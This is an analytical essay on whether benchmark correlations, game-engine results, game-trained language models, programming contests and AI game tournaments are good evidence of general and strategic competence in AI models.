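The harder tasks came from AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections in which a model has to act over many rounds. Ruan and colleagues fitted a curve to weaker models and used it to predict the scores of the best ones, GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The predictions were accurate, although the best models scored more than ten points higher than those used for the fit. When the team converted the curve into weights on the original benchmarks, programming had the most weight.

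That directly supports treating a programming score as a sign of wider ability, but it rests on three held-out results, and the models are old. Programming may have a large weight because it builds habits that help an agent, or because agent tasks in 2024 required a lot of code and exact commands. The equation can't be used to distinguish these explanations, since it only describes which models did well at both programming and agent tasks.

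Zhu ran a more recent test on four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work. GDPval consists of professional tasks, and the others cover terminal work and conversations that require tool use. Zhu hid each benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation between models, and a version with three factors accounted for 81%. The average predicted better than the three factors under a different family of statistical methods.

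Release timing and scale alone accounted for 46%, so much of the 77% could be predicted without any test scores. The eleven benchmarks also included the other three work benchmarks, and Zhu did not test hiding all four at once, so it is unclear how well academic tests alone would have predicted the work scores.

### Two explanations for the general factor

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one.

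In the deep world, training that made a model better at programming contests would probably also make it better at negotiation, while in the contingent world someone would have to train it to negotiate as well. Epoch mentions AlphaGo as a case that looks contingent, because it was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early language models looked closer to the deep case, since training on ordinary web text improved them at many language tasks that had previously needed specialised systems.

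Epoch counts its second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models were strong at that without being exceptional at advanced mathematics. The evidence is indeed slight and comes from models up to 2025, and the truth could lie anywhere between the two worlds. Training experiments can settle the question, but correlations between benchmark scores can't, because they would appear in either world.

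### Strategic competence in the test batteries

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Kearns notes that users care much less about a model's score on any one mathematics benchmark than about whether it can do mathematics. Wrong answer keys, or test questions that leaked into the training data, can make the score a poor measure of that ability. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which an AI model's size influences its abilities and its abilities influence its scores, allowing for measurement error. This approach predicted results on unfamiliar tests better than methods based on scaling laws. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 53% came with any evidence of construct validity, according to Zhu.

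For strategic competence the difficulty is more basic, because hardly any of these batteries (sets of tests) try to measure it.

| Study | What the tests cover | Nearest thing to strategic competence |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić | Academic subjects, common sense, truthfulness | Multiple-choice questions on marketing and US foreign policy |
| Maimon and colleagues | Language tasks, including summaries, dialogue, law and medicine | Social and ethical judgement |
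| Krakauer, main analysis | Knowledge, mathematics, science, programming | None |
| Ruan and colleagues | Knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming | Agent tasks over many rounds, as the result to predict |
| Zhu | Knowledge, scientific coding, long documents, instructions, paid work | Professional tasks and conversations with tool use |
| Epoch AI | Mathematics, coding, reasoning, vision, computer use | Video games, including Factorio |

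No battery in the table has a test built to combine a long-term goal, an open setting, incomplete information and other agents who respond. Epoch's battery comes closest because it includes games. Balrog, a collection of games, had about the same weight on the first component as several reasoning tests, which suggests that planning in a game improves along with general capability. But these games have no rival who studies the model's play and adapts to it.

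Such tests are harder to include in the ECI because Epoch AI requires every benchmark to have a score between 0 and 1. This excludes benchmarks that rate models by Elo, the system used in chess, even though head-to-head ratings are a natural way to score contests between strategists. The obstacle is not fundamental, since Zhu's table includes one Elo-rated benchmark.

Even adding a good test of strategy might not be enough. The ADeLe Team, the researchers behind the "general scales" project, objects that factor analysis detects only abilities on which the models in the table differ. If no current model could hold a business coalition together for a year, every model would score zero on a test of that ability, and the scores could not correlate with anything. The same would happen if every model succeeded. This matters less in people because the structure of their abilities is fairly stable,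 but each generation of AI models can change that structure. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) uses the term "dimension gap" for abilities that the tests do not probe or on which models vary too little to reveal them.

How much can a general factor indicate about an ability nobody tested? Suppose a contest score correlates with the factor at a, and strategic competence correlates with it at b. The correlation between the contest and strategic competence can then lie anywhere in the range

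$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

Epoch's benchmarks have a median correlation of 0.90 with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If a contest's scores correlate with the ECI at that level (a = 0.9), and the ECI correlates with strategic competence at a hypothetical b = 0.5, then the correlation between contest scores and strategic competence could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.83. The contest could be an excellent guide to strategic competence or almost no guide at all. The actual value of b will remain unknown until someone measures strategic competence.

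It is reasonable to think b is positive, because 131 of 133 benchmarks rise with the first component and the next one probably will too. But the 133 were not a random sample of abilities. People build benchmarks for tasks they can score cheaply, and developers then work to improve on those tasks. A year-long negotiation is expensive to run and difficult to mark, so it is less likely to become a benchmark.

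Research on creativity offers a partial comparison, since the usual test batteries also leave it out. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), one factor explained 81.5% of the variance across 83 models and six creative domains. After controlling for fluid reasoning, a single factor still explained 76.8%. Reasoning scores can therefore miss large, consistent differences between models, but this doesn't show that creativity is a separate ability, because reasoning is only part of general capability.

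In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tried to avoid results that depend on which models were included. They defined 18 scales in advance, for demands such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular sciences. They rated each question on every scale, estimated how much of each demand a model can handle, and compared the two to predict whether the model would succeed. They applied the method to 15 models and 63 tasks.

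The predictions held up fairly well on unfamiliar tasks. According to the ADeLe Team, when the method compared a question that OpenAI's o1 got right with one it got wrong, it gave the first a higher chance of success about 81% of the time, compared with 85% on familiar tasks. In principle, someone could rate a trade negotiation on the same scales, but its demands would depend on how shrewd the opponent is, whereas an exam question's demands are fixed. The 18 scales might also omit something that negotiators need. For an ability that existing test batteries do not represent, Zhu recommends checking the test against an outside measure, which for negotiation could be the value of the deals a model secures.

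## What training for one game or contest teaches an AI system

Researchers have trained language models on one game or contest and then tested whether the training helps with other tasks. The results have been mixed. Nobody can test chess engines this way because of how they work.

### How chess and Go programs become superhuman

A chess engine combines evaluation with search. The evaluation function e(s) gives a position s a number that estimates how good it is for the player about to move. Older engines calculated this from rules that programmers wrote, such as a count of the pieces, while Stockfish now uses a small neural network. The search then looks ahead. If $s_a$ is the position after move a, the value of s at a search depth of d is

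$$V_d(s) = \max_a\,[-V_{d-1}(s_a)], \qquad V_0(s) = e(s)$$

The minus sign is there because a position that is good for one player is bad for the other. The engine scores each move as if the opponent will choose the most damaging reply, the engine will then choose its own best answer, and so on until the search reaches depth zero, where the evaluation function rates the position.

Chess positions often have about 30 legal moves, so looking ahead two moves for each player means examining $30^4$, or 810,000, positions. An engine can skip most of them. Once it finds a reply that makes a candidate move worse than one it has already examined, it can stop checking replies to that move. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, gives the same answer as the full search, and if the engine examines moves in an ideal order, it cuts the 810,000 positions to about 1,800. The engine uses the time it saves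 to look further ahead.

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues introduced in 2017, learned its evaluation by playing against itself. Its neural network takes in a position and puts out a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search then explores many lines of play, and at each position it follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

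Q is the average result of the lines that began with move a, and P is the network's probability for that move. N(s) counts the visits to the position, N(s,a) counts how often the search has tried the move, and c sets the balance between the two parts. The search therefore explores a move if it has led to good results so far, or if the network gives it a high probability and the search has hardly tried it. After several hundred explorations, the most-visited move is usually better than the network's own first choice.

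Self-play turns the improvement from search into training data. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game, without using any human games, and adjusts its network to predict the moves the search selected and the eventual winner. It then repeats the process with the improved network. After about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, it was stronger at chess than the version of Stockfish that Silver and colleagues used for comparison.

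Silver and colleagues used the same training procedure for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but they trained a new network from scratch for each game, so the general part was the procedure. The chess network takes in an encoding of an 8×8 board and chooses from a list of 4,672 possible moves, so it cannot take actions outside chess, such as making an offer to a supplier.

The search does not carry over either. It requires an exact model of which position follows each move, and self-play requires a huge number of finished games with an undisputed result. A firm planning a price cut has no simulator that shows how its competitors will respond, and it can't replay the year a million times.

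### Blind spots in chess and Go

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence*, a forum post, rates the engine at 3700, compared with a human record of 2882. By the Elo formula, the highest-rated human in history could expect to score less than one point in 100 games against it. The comparison is rough because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines, but nobody doubts that Stockfish would win.

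*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* also describes a position, known as a fortress, that Stockfish misjudges and a beginner can read. White has extra pieces, but they can't accomplish anything because the position is blocked, and Black just moves the king back and forth. Stockfish rates White as clearly winning because White has more material and the search finds nothing wrong. Its evaluation changes only when the search gets close enough to the fifty-move rule, which allows a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. According to the post, Leela Chess Zero, which relies more heavily on a neural network, does no better on such positions.

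A constructed position doesn't show how often Stockfish fails to recognise fortresses in real games. The post adds only one other case, a puzzle that the author and a friend correctly calculated was a draw while the engine still evaluated it as a win, but the record of that position has been lost. A comment on the post gives a plausible reason why the weakness has lasted. Every change to Stockfish has to pass a long series of test games between versions of the engine, and according to the comment, fortresses are so rare that recognising them has not added enough strength to justify the extra code. The commenter thinks it would be fairly easy to build a slightly weaker Stockfish that handled them.

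*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a weakness in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The researchers froze KataGo and trained a second program purely to beat it. The second program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it did not play Go well by ordinary standards. Its main trick was to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo did not respond until it was too late. Human experts could learn the trick and beat strong programs without a computer's help.

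KataGo had learned mainly from games against itself. If neither side ever tries to surround a ring, the network gets little practice at defending one, however many games it plays. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried adding such games to the training, using hand-made positions and repeated rounds of attack and defence. They also tried a different type of network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, most of which found other ways to use a ring.

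These weaknesses don't make either program a poor player. The forum post concludes that an AI system could have such gaps and still defeat people in a conflict that mattered. But a rating measures average results against the opponents a program has faced. Strategic competence includes coping with a rival who has studied you and is looking for your weak point, and even within Go, a very high rating was poor evidence of that ability.

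### Language models trained on chess

Unlike a chess engine, a language model trained on chess can also be tested on other tasks. Most of the experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a high reward.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 19,200 positions from chess puzzles. They gave each model a position and a list of the legal moves, and asked it to reason before choosing one. One version of the training gave a reward of 1 for the best move and 0 for any other. Another gave a graded reward equal to the estimated chance of winning after the chosen move. The estimate came from the network that Ruoss and colleagues had trained on positions annotated by an engine. That network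 solves 95.4% of such puzzles.

The graded reward generally worked better, and the reason lies in the training method. For each position the model produces several answers, and the method compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

Answers with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and the rest less likely. If every answer earns 0, the model learns nothing from that position because no answer scores better than another. A model that finds the best move 2% of the time will miss it in all eight attempts about 85% of the time. A graded reward still gives higher scores to the less bad moves. Two of the three models learned nothing useful from the all-or-nothing reward.

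Even with the graded reward, the models levelled off at 25 to 30% of puzzles solved, while Hwang and colleagues put human experts at 60 to 80%. Before the reinforcement learning began, they had two models imitate 1,000 examples of chess reasoning from o3, OpenAI's much stronger model. Those two models then wrote longer and more orderly analyses, but neither solved more puzzles, and one solved fewer.

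Hwang and colleagues think the models lacked basic knowledge of chess. Before the chess training, none of them ever gave the correct position after a sequence of up to five moves. When they had to choose the better of two moves, the best score was 53.7%, while random guessing would score about 50%. On this view, reinforcement learning mainly strengthens knowledge a model already has, and it works so well in mathematics because models have already been trained on so much mathematics.

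The explanation is plausible but unproven. Ciancarini and Pareschi point out that chess is also common in public text. Longer training or larger models might have produced better results. Hwang and colleagues mention ChessLLM, a model that trained on 20 billion tokens (word fragments) of complete games and reached a rating of 1788. They warn that such training can also make a model answer ordinary questions in scraps of chess notation.

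The study's main results cover only chess puzzles, so they can't show whether anything carried over to other tasks. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) measured this in *ChessArena*. They first trained Qwen3-8B, a general model with 8 billion parameters, to imitate chess discussions and exercises. They then trained it to imitate about 21,000 answers from stronger language models, selected because the chosen move was among Stockfish's top three. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on 56,000 positions, with a reward of 0.6 for a top-three move, 0.3 for a legal move and 0.1 for using the right format.

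Training raised the model's rating on the project's own scale from 1335 to 1776 when the prompt listed the legal moves. A player that picked legal moves at random was rated 1524, so the model went from worse than random to clearly better. The share of puzzles it solved rose from 1.4% to 10.5%. Without the list of legal moves, its rating was only 1472, and Liu, He and colleagues concede that it may still rely more on memorised patterns than on an understanding of strategy.

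They then tested several versions of the model on tasks that had nothing to do with chess:

| Training added to Qwen3-8B | Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | Working out what code does (CruxEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9 | 25.2 | 18.6 | 73.3 |
| Chess imitation | 30.4 | 27.5 | 15.4 | 68.0 |
| Chess imitation, then chess rewards | 48.0 | 25.2 | 19.3 | 72.3 |
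| Chess imitation, then mathematics rewards | 42.4 | 25.2 | 19.7 | 73.3 |
| Mathematics rewards only | 28.0 | 25.2 | 21.3 | 77.5 |

The score on logic puzzles, which ask, for example, who lives in which of four houses and owns which phone, given ten clues, rose sharply from 25.9 to 48.0. The other scores in the table hardly improved with chess training. The model trained only on chess has the same programming score as the original, although the main text of *ChessArena* lists programming among the improvements. AIME has 30 problems, so the gain of 0.7 percentage points is about a fifth of one problem.

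The table also gives reason to doubt that chess strategy produced the improvement in logic. The model scored 42.4 when it practised mathematics after the chess imitation, with no chess rewards, but only 28.0 with mathematics practice alone. The imitation stage therefore seems to have prepared the model to benefit from whatever practice followed. In that stage, it imitated step-by-step analyses from stronger models, each hundreds of words long. In the sample answers, the trained model worked through the clues in order and checked its solution at the end, which the original did not. It could have learned those habits from stronger models' answers on almost any subject. The comparison doesn't include a model that imitated answers on another subject, such as cooking or tax law, which would show whether the chess mattered.

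### From simple games to mathematics

The best-known claim of broad transfer involves games far simpler than chess. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play against themselves at tic-tac-toe, a small negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses three cards and a single round of betting. As in AlphaZero's training, the same model played both sides, so its opponent improved as it did, and the only reward was the result of the game. The training data contained no mathematics or science questions.

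The researchers tested each model on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge. They also trained a separate copy to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model. The table gives average scores.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
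| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play helped all five models. The three base models, which had learned to continue text but had little or no training in answering questions, gained 8 to 10.5 points. The other two had already been trained to answer questions. One gained only 2.0 points, and the other, which had specifically learned to reason, gained only 1.4.

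Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base did worse against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash than a player making random moves. It won 17.5% of games at tic-tac-toe, compared with 24.5% for the random player, and 21.5% at Kuhn poker, compared with 31.3%. A model that understood the rules but chose badly would not normally do worse than chance, so it probably often failed to produce a legal move in the required format. Some of the large gains from training may therefore come from learning to give a usable answer.

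Learning to finish answers in the right format can't explain all of the gains. Imitating expert games should also teach that, yet self-play beat imitation on all five models. When Liu, Yu and colleagues replaced self-play with a random opponent, training collapsed. Against a fixed opponent, a smaller version of Gemini, the model improved somewhat, then stalled as it learned to exploit that opponent's patterns of play. So the gains seem to depend on facing an opponent that keeps adapting.

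Liu, Yu and colleagues suggest that the models learned ways of reasoning that are useful beyond games. In Kuhn poker, for example, a player with the lowest card who faces a bet loses one chip by folding and two by calling, so it is natural to work through each case and compare them. Another AI model, GPT-4.1, classified the reasoning patterns in the trained model's written output. Working case by case appeared in 72% of its games and 71% of its mathematics solutions. Calculating expected values appeared in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. These percentages are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it, because good mathematics solutions often work case by case however a model was trained.

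The results are less impressive for strategy. Liu, Yu and colleagues compared their three-game model with an ordinary instruction-trained model on six games, three of which the three-game model had not trained on. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the three-game model won 59.5% on average and the ordinary one 57.6%, so self-play had brought a poor player up to roughly the level that standard training provides. In the negotiation game, which the three-game model had trained on, it won 33.2% and the ordinary one 46.2%.

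*Stratagem* (2026) builds on this method. With an instruction-trained model, it reports scores 6.6 and 7.5 points above SPIRAL's on two mathematics contests, but only 1.6 points higher on graduate-level science questions and 0.3 on programming. The game training seems to help most with competition mathematics, which is itself a bounded domain.

In *Play to Generalize* (2025), Xie, Ma and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a 7-billion-parameter image-and-text model a two-player version of the arcade game Snake and a task about rotated objects. On average, the model improved more on three visual mathematics benchmarks than MM-Eureka, which had been trained on mathematics. Snake helped more with questions about coordinates, and the rotation task helped more with questions about angles and lengths, as we'd expect if specific skills carried over.

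The game prompts contained mathematical advice. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o write instructions, such as to find the nearest apple by calculating its distance along the grid, and these contributed to the improvement in mathematics. The model saw no worked solutions or equations, but it did practise some mathematics.

The paper also reports that the model's total score on seven unfamiliar Atari games nearly doubled, from 1,253 to 2,251. Ms. Pacman accounts for 700 of the extra 998 points and Space Invaders for another 195. The score in Pong didn't change, and in Breakout it fell from 9 to 0. Different games award points on different scales, so the total makes the improvement look more general than it was.

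Training on a larger collection of games may have broader effects. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 tasks, including puzzles and arcade games that show the screen as a grid of text symbols. The trained model solved 63.48% of problems from Reasoning Gym, a set of computer-generated puzzles, which was more than the original model or versions trained on mathematics or on code. But Reasoning Gym includes logic puzzles and small games, so it is more similar to the training tasks than it sounds.

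Transfer from games to other reasoning tasks thus looks more promising in these models than far transfer from chess lessons does in children. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models that gained the most still had the most to learn in basic skills. All the models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems are thought to have, and the gains shrank as models became better trained. The experiments measured only abilities. Narrow training can also make a model's behaviour worse, and detecting that takes different tests.

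### Results in competitive programming

Among bounded domains, general models have overtaken specialised ones most visibly in programming contests. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that o3, a general model, beat o1-ioi, which engineers had tuned for the informatics olympiad, by more than 180 points.

The paper's Codeforces ratings help separate the effects of training from those of the engineers' procedure. Extra training on programming raised the rating from o1's 1673 to 1807, and the procedure raised it to 2214, a gain about three times as large. The procedure also depended on very many attempts. With 10,000 submissions per problem at the olympiad instead of the permitted 50, o1-ioi would have scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold. The better-trained o3 had a Codeforces rating about 500 points higher than o1-ioi's best, without such a procedure.

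The improvement extended beyond contests. o3 solved about 72% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, while o1 solved about 49%. A procedure for sorting 10,000 candidate programs would have helped little there, because the work involves finding the right files in a large existing codebase and changing them without breaking anything else.

OpenAI gave o3 more reinforcement learning in general, and the paper includes no version trained without contest problems, so the results don't show that contest practice made o3 better at fixing software. Both scores could have risen because the training included both kinds of task. Correlations between benchmarks leave the same uncertainty.

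The 2025 ICPC finals are a clearer example of general models at work. OpenAI's entry solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team. GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental reasoning model solved the hardest. The system's first submission was correct on each of those 11 problems, while the hardest took nine submissions. The experimental model also chose which programs to submit, which the hand-written procedure had done for o1-ioi.

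### Contest wins as evidence of breadth

A win by a general model is better evidence of wide ability than a win by a specialised system, partly because we already know the specialised system's limits. Stockfish can't negotiate or fix software, so no chess result could change our estimate of how well it would do either. Whether a general model can do these things is an open question, so a win can change our estimate.

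How far it moves depends on how likely a model with narrow abilities would be to win the same contest. Suppose we think it equally likely that a model is broadly able or narrowly able, and that a broadly able one would win a contest 60% of the time. If a narrow model would win only 15% of the time, then after a win the probability that the model is broadly able is

$$\frac{0.60}{0.60 + 0.15} = 0.80$$

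Now suppose the developer has trained the model on thousands of similar problems and built a procedure for selecting among its answers. That might raise a narrow model's chance of winning to 50%. The same win then puts the probability that the model has general ability at 0.60/1.10, or about 0.55, barely above the 0.50 we started with. These percentages are invented, but they show why a developer's account of the training matters as much as the score.

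On this reasoning, OpenAI's ICPC result, for which the company says it did no special training, is better evidence of breadth than even an olympiad gold medal won by o1-ioi within the normal limits would have been. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders could check how much contest practice the ICPC models had, and stronger still if the same models did well at a kind of problem their developers had not prepared them for.

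Many of a broadly capable model's abilities have little to do with strategy. A model that solves 12 hard programming problems probably also reasons well about physics or finds errors in a spreadsheet, but those problems didn't require it to guess what a competitor was hiding or to change its plan when a partner broke an agreement.

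## How high-scoring general models do in games and strategic work

Researchers have tested general models in games and open-ended work, including some models that already excelled at mathematics and code. Results have changed so much within a year that the date of each test matters.

### Chess against a random player and a weak engine

In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had more than 50 language models play full games of chess, first against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. On its turn, a model could ask to see the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move. It lost if it gave three invalid answers in a row or used ten exchanges without moving.

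Most of the models could not reliably beat the random player. The 15 reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering, won 45.4% of their games on average. The 29 other models won 0.7% and lost 71.9% by breaking the rules of the exchange. GPT-4o avoided such errors but could rarely checkmate the random player, and it drew 90% of its games, most of which ran nearly to the limit of 100 moves.

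Some of the best models then played Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable strength. The strongest was o3 at low reasoning effort, rated 758 on the chess.com scale, slightly above the average player. Kolasani and colleagues conclude that the models' strong reasoning in other domains did not fully carry over to chess. Some of it did, since chess scores correlated moderately with scores on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest programming.

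That conclusion is fair for those models, but part of the weakness came from the way they had to play. When the program supplied the board and the legal moves, so that o4-mini only had to choose a move, its score against the random player rose from 73.3 to 96.7, on a scale where 50 means as many wins as losses. Writing the board in a different notation raised its score almost as much. Grok 3 Mini gained 10 points from the first change and hardly anything from the second. With 30 games per setting, a 10-point difference could be chance, but o4-mini's gain is too large for that. A model whose results depend this much on how someone writes down the position would be hard to rely on for strategy.

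o3 could probably also earn a rating higher than 758. Kolasani and colleagues rated it against the engine only at its low setting, and at its medium setting it won all 30 games against the random player.

### Ten games and 39 models

Google's public Game Arena for AI models began with chess. In early 2026 Google added poker and Werewolf, a game in which players with secret roles try to work out from talk and votes who is lying. According to Google, the models could spot a player whose votes did not match their public claims and use the mismatch to win over teammates. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash then held the top places in all three games.

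Werewolf is a closer test of strategic competence than chess, because the other players hide information and respond to what they hear. But long conversations give a model more chances to break the required format. In a tournament of Secret Mafia, a similar game, errors affected about half of the more than 6,000 games, and a few error-prone models distorted the rankings.

In November 2026, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues published a much larger set of results in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, covering 147,015 matches between 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Five of the ten games are board games with nothing hidden, including chess and checkers. Three involve private information: poker, a version of the board game Hex with hidden stones, and a bargaining game. In the last two, teams of two copies of the same model have to cooperate. All the researchers work at Google DeepMind or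 at Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, and a Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, came first overall.

Each game counts equally towards the overall rating. The table gives the ranks of some of the models in four games. All 39 models played the first three, and 28 played poker.

| Model | Overall | Chess | Bargaining | Dots and Boxes | Poker (of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 39 | did not play |
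| Claude Fable 5.2 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 1 | did not play |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8 | 26 | 30 | 7 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17 | 6 | 33 | 21 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27 | 38 | 24 | 23 | 12 |

The best model overall came last at Dots and Boxes, a pencil-and-paper game in which players draw lines and claim the squares they complete. It produced about 46,000 tokens per turn in that game, more than twice as many as any other model, so it may have lost because it failed to finish its turns. GPT-6 Astra did well in all four games. Gemini 3.5 Flash was sixth at chess and last at poker, while Claude Opus 4.6 was second from last at chess and in the top half at poker.

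### Whether the rankings agree

Among the 28 models that played poker, the rank correlations calculated from the published ratings are 0.50 between chess and bargaining, 0.39 between poker and bargaining, and 0.34 between chess and poker. These are well below the median of 0.73 that Epoch AI found between ordinary benchmarks. With 28 models, a correlation of 0.34 is only borderline statistically significant.

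Adding the 11 models that did not play poker raises the correlation between chess and bargaining to 0.62. Several of these models are recent and strong at both games, so they widen the range of ability, which strengthens the correlation as it did for benchmark scores.

Averaging over many games gives a better prediction of how agents will do in another game. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) tested AI agents on ten modern strategy board games with three players each. A ranking averaged over nine games correctly predicted which of two agents would do better in the tenth 83.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy varied considerably from game to game. One agent did consistently well in all ten games but led in none, so picking the best agent at any single game would have missed it.

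Results are less consistent in simple games from economics. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026), the best model varied noticeably across five games. Model size had a correlation of 0.66 with performance in Cournot duopoly, where two firms each decide how much to produce and the total sets the price. The correlation was only 0.24 in Colonel Blotto, where players divide troops between battlefields, and 0.12 in the stag hunt, where two players gain most if each trusts the other to cooperate. Size therefore accounts for about 44% of the variation in Cournot duopoly and 1% in the stag hunt. This is probably because Cournot duopoly rewards calculation, while success in a stag hunt depends on guessing whether the other player will cooperate.

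Newer versions of a model usually beat older ones in Game Arena, as they would if game results simply followed general capability. However, GPT-5.5 has a higher overall rating than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5 has a higher one than Claude Opus 5.5. In both pairs the older model cost much more per turn, with Claude Opus 5 at about 17 cents and Claude Opus 5.5 at about 4. The ratings therefore compare models at particular levels of effort, and the newer model might win if it were given as much thinking time.

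Effort could also explain part of the apparent difference in talent between models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly equal overall ratings in the first round of results, but Opus 5 beat Sol at every board game except chess, and Sol won at bargaining and poker (118 to 82). Plomecka and colleagues note that Opus 5 used 1.7 to 2.9 times as many reasoning tokens per turn as Sol in the board games it won, while Sol used about twice as many as Opus 5 in poker and bargaining.

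### Skill profiles and bargaining

Plomecka and colleagues also tried to describe what each model is good at. They asked 15 AI researchers to rate how much each game demands of six skills, from 0 to 5. The skills were planning, tactics, spatial reasoning, reasoning under uncertainty, social reasoning and language. A model's score for skill d is then essentially

$$s_d = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} m_g\, e_{g,d}$$

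Here G is the number of games the model played, $m_g$ is how far its expected result in game g is above or below an even score, and $e_{g,d}$ is the researchers' rating of how much the game demands the skill.

By this measure Gemini 4 Carbon was at or near the top for all six skills. But demand ratings are never negative, so winning a game raises a model's score on every skill the game involves, even slightly. A model that won only by tactics would still get some credit for planning. The profiles are useful for checking which skills a set of games covers and for rough comparisons between models. They don't measure social reasoning separately from winning at games that people consider social.

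The bargaining game resembles real strategic work more than the other nine games do. Two models divide a collection of books, hats and basketballs. Each is given only its own values for the items. They exchange messages and take turns making offers, and both get nothing if they don't agree in time.

The differences between models were small in the bargaining game. Based on the ratings, the tenth-ranked model would score on average about 98 points in 100 games of chess against the thirtieth, but only about 60 in 100 rounds of bargaining. Better models may gain less when the other side can refuse every offer, or luck in the values each side receives may hide their advantage.

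The ratings also count each negotiation only as a win, a draw or a loss. A deal that is excellent for both sides therefore counts the same as a poor one with the same winner, although a company would care a lot about the difference. A better test would measure how much value a model secures over many deals with partners who remember how it behaved.

### Long games with luck

*Slay the Spire* is a single-player video game about building a deck of cards and fighting a series of enemies. One attempt takes hundreds of decisions, and choosing a poor card early can cause a defeat much later. The SpireClimb benchmark covers the game and its sequel. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the best models, which could barely win months earlier, now won more than 90% of SpireClimb attempts at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest.

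In an earlier test of the sequel, by contrast, leading models won no games in five set-ups, according to The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2*. The developers report that human players win 16% of the time at the lowest difficulty, though that figure presumably includes many casual players.

The Decoder's article describes a research project, AgenticSTS, that got better results by changing the agent's memory. An ordinary agent keeps a growing record of everything it has seen and done. AgenticSTS instead builds a short prompt for each decision from organised notes on the rules, the current situation and useful tactics. The basic version won 3 of 10 games, and a version with a library of tactics won 6 of 10. A difference that large would occur by chance more than a third of the time, so the library may not have helped. But even 3 wins is better than none, so some of the early failure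 was probably due to how the agents kept track of a long game.

These results are evidence of long-term planning under chance, which chess does not test. However, the enemies in *Slay the Spire* follow fixed patterns and do not adapt to the player. A model can also learn a lot about a popular game from text on the internet.

Epoch AI chose a more obscure board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, to test whether models can learn from experience. In July 2026 it reported that leading models did not improve over 30 playthroughs and scored far below expert humans. By October, GPT-6 Astra was getting a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Epoch AI then banned the card and now tests all new models without it. Finding the strongest option in the rules is a strategic skill, and good human players do it too, but a score that depends on one card is weak evidence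 of how well the model plays otherwise.

### Games with unknown rules

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, goes further and gives no instructions. The system has to work out the rules and goal of each small game by trying actions and observing their effects. People can solve all of these games.

The score rewards efficiency as well as success. If people need h actions for a level and the AI system needs a, its score for that level is roughly

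$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

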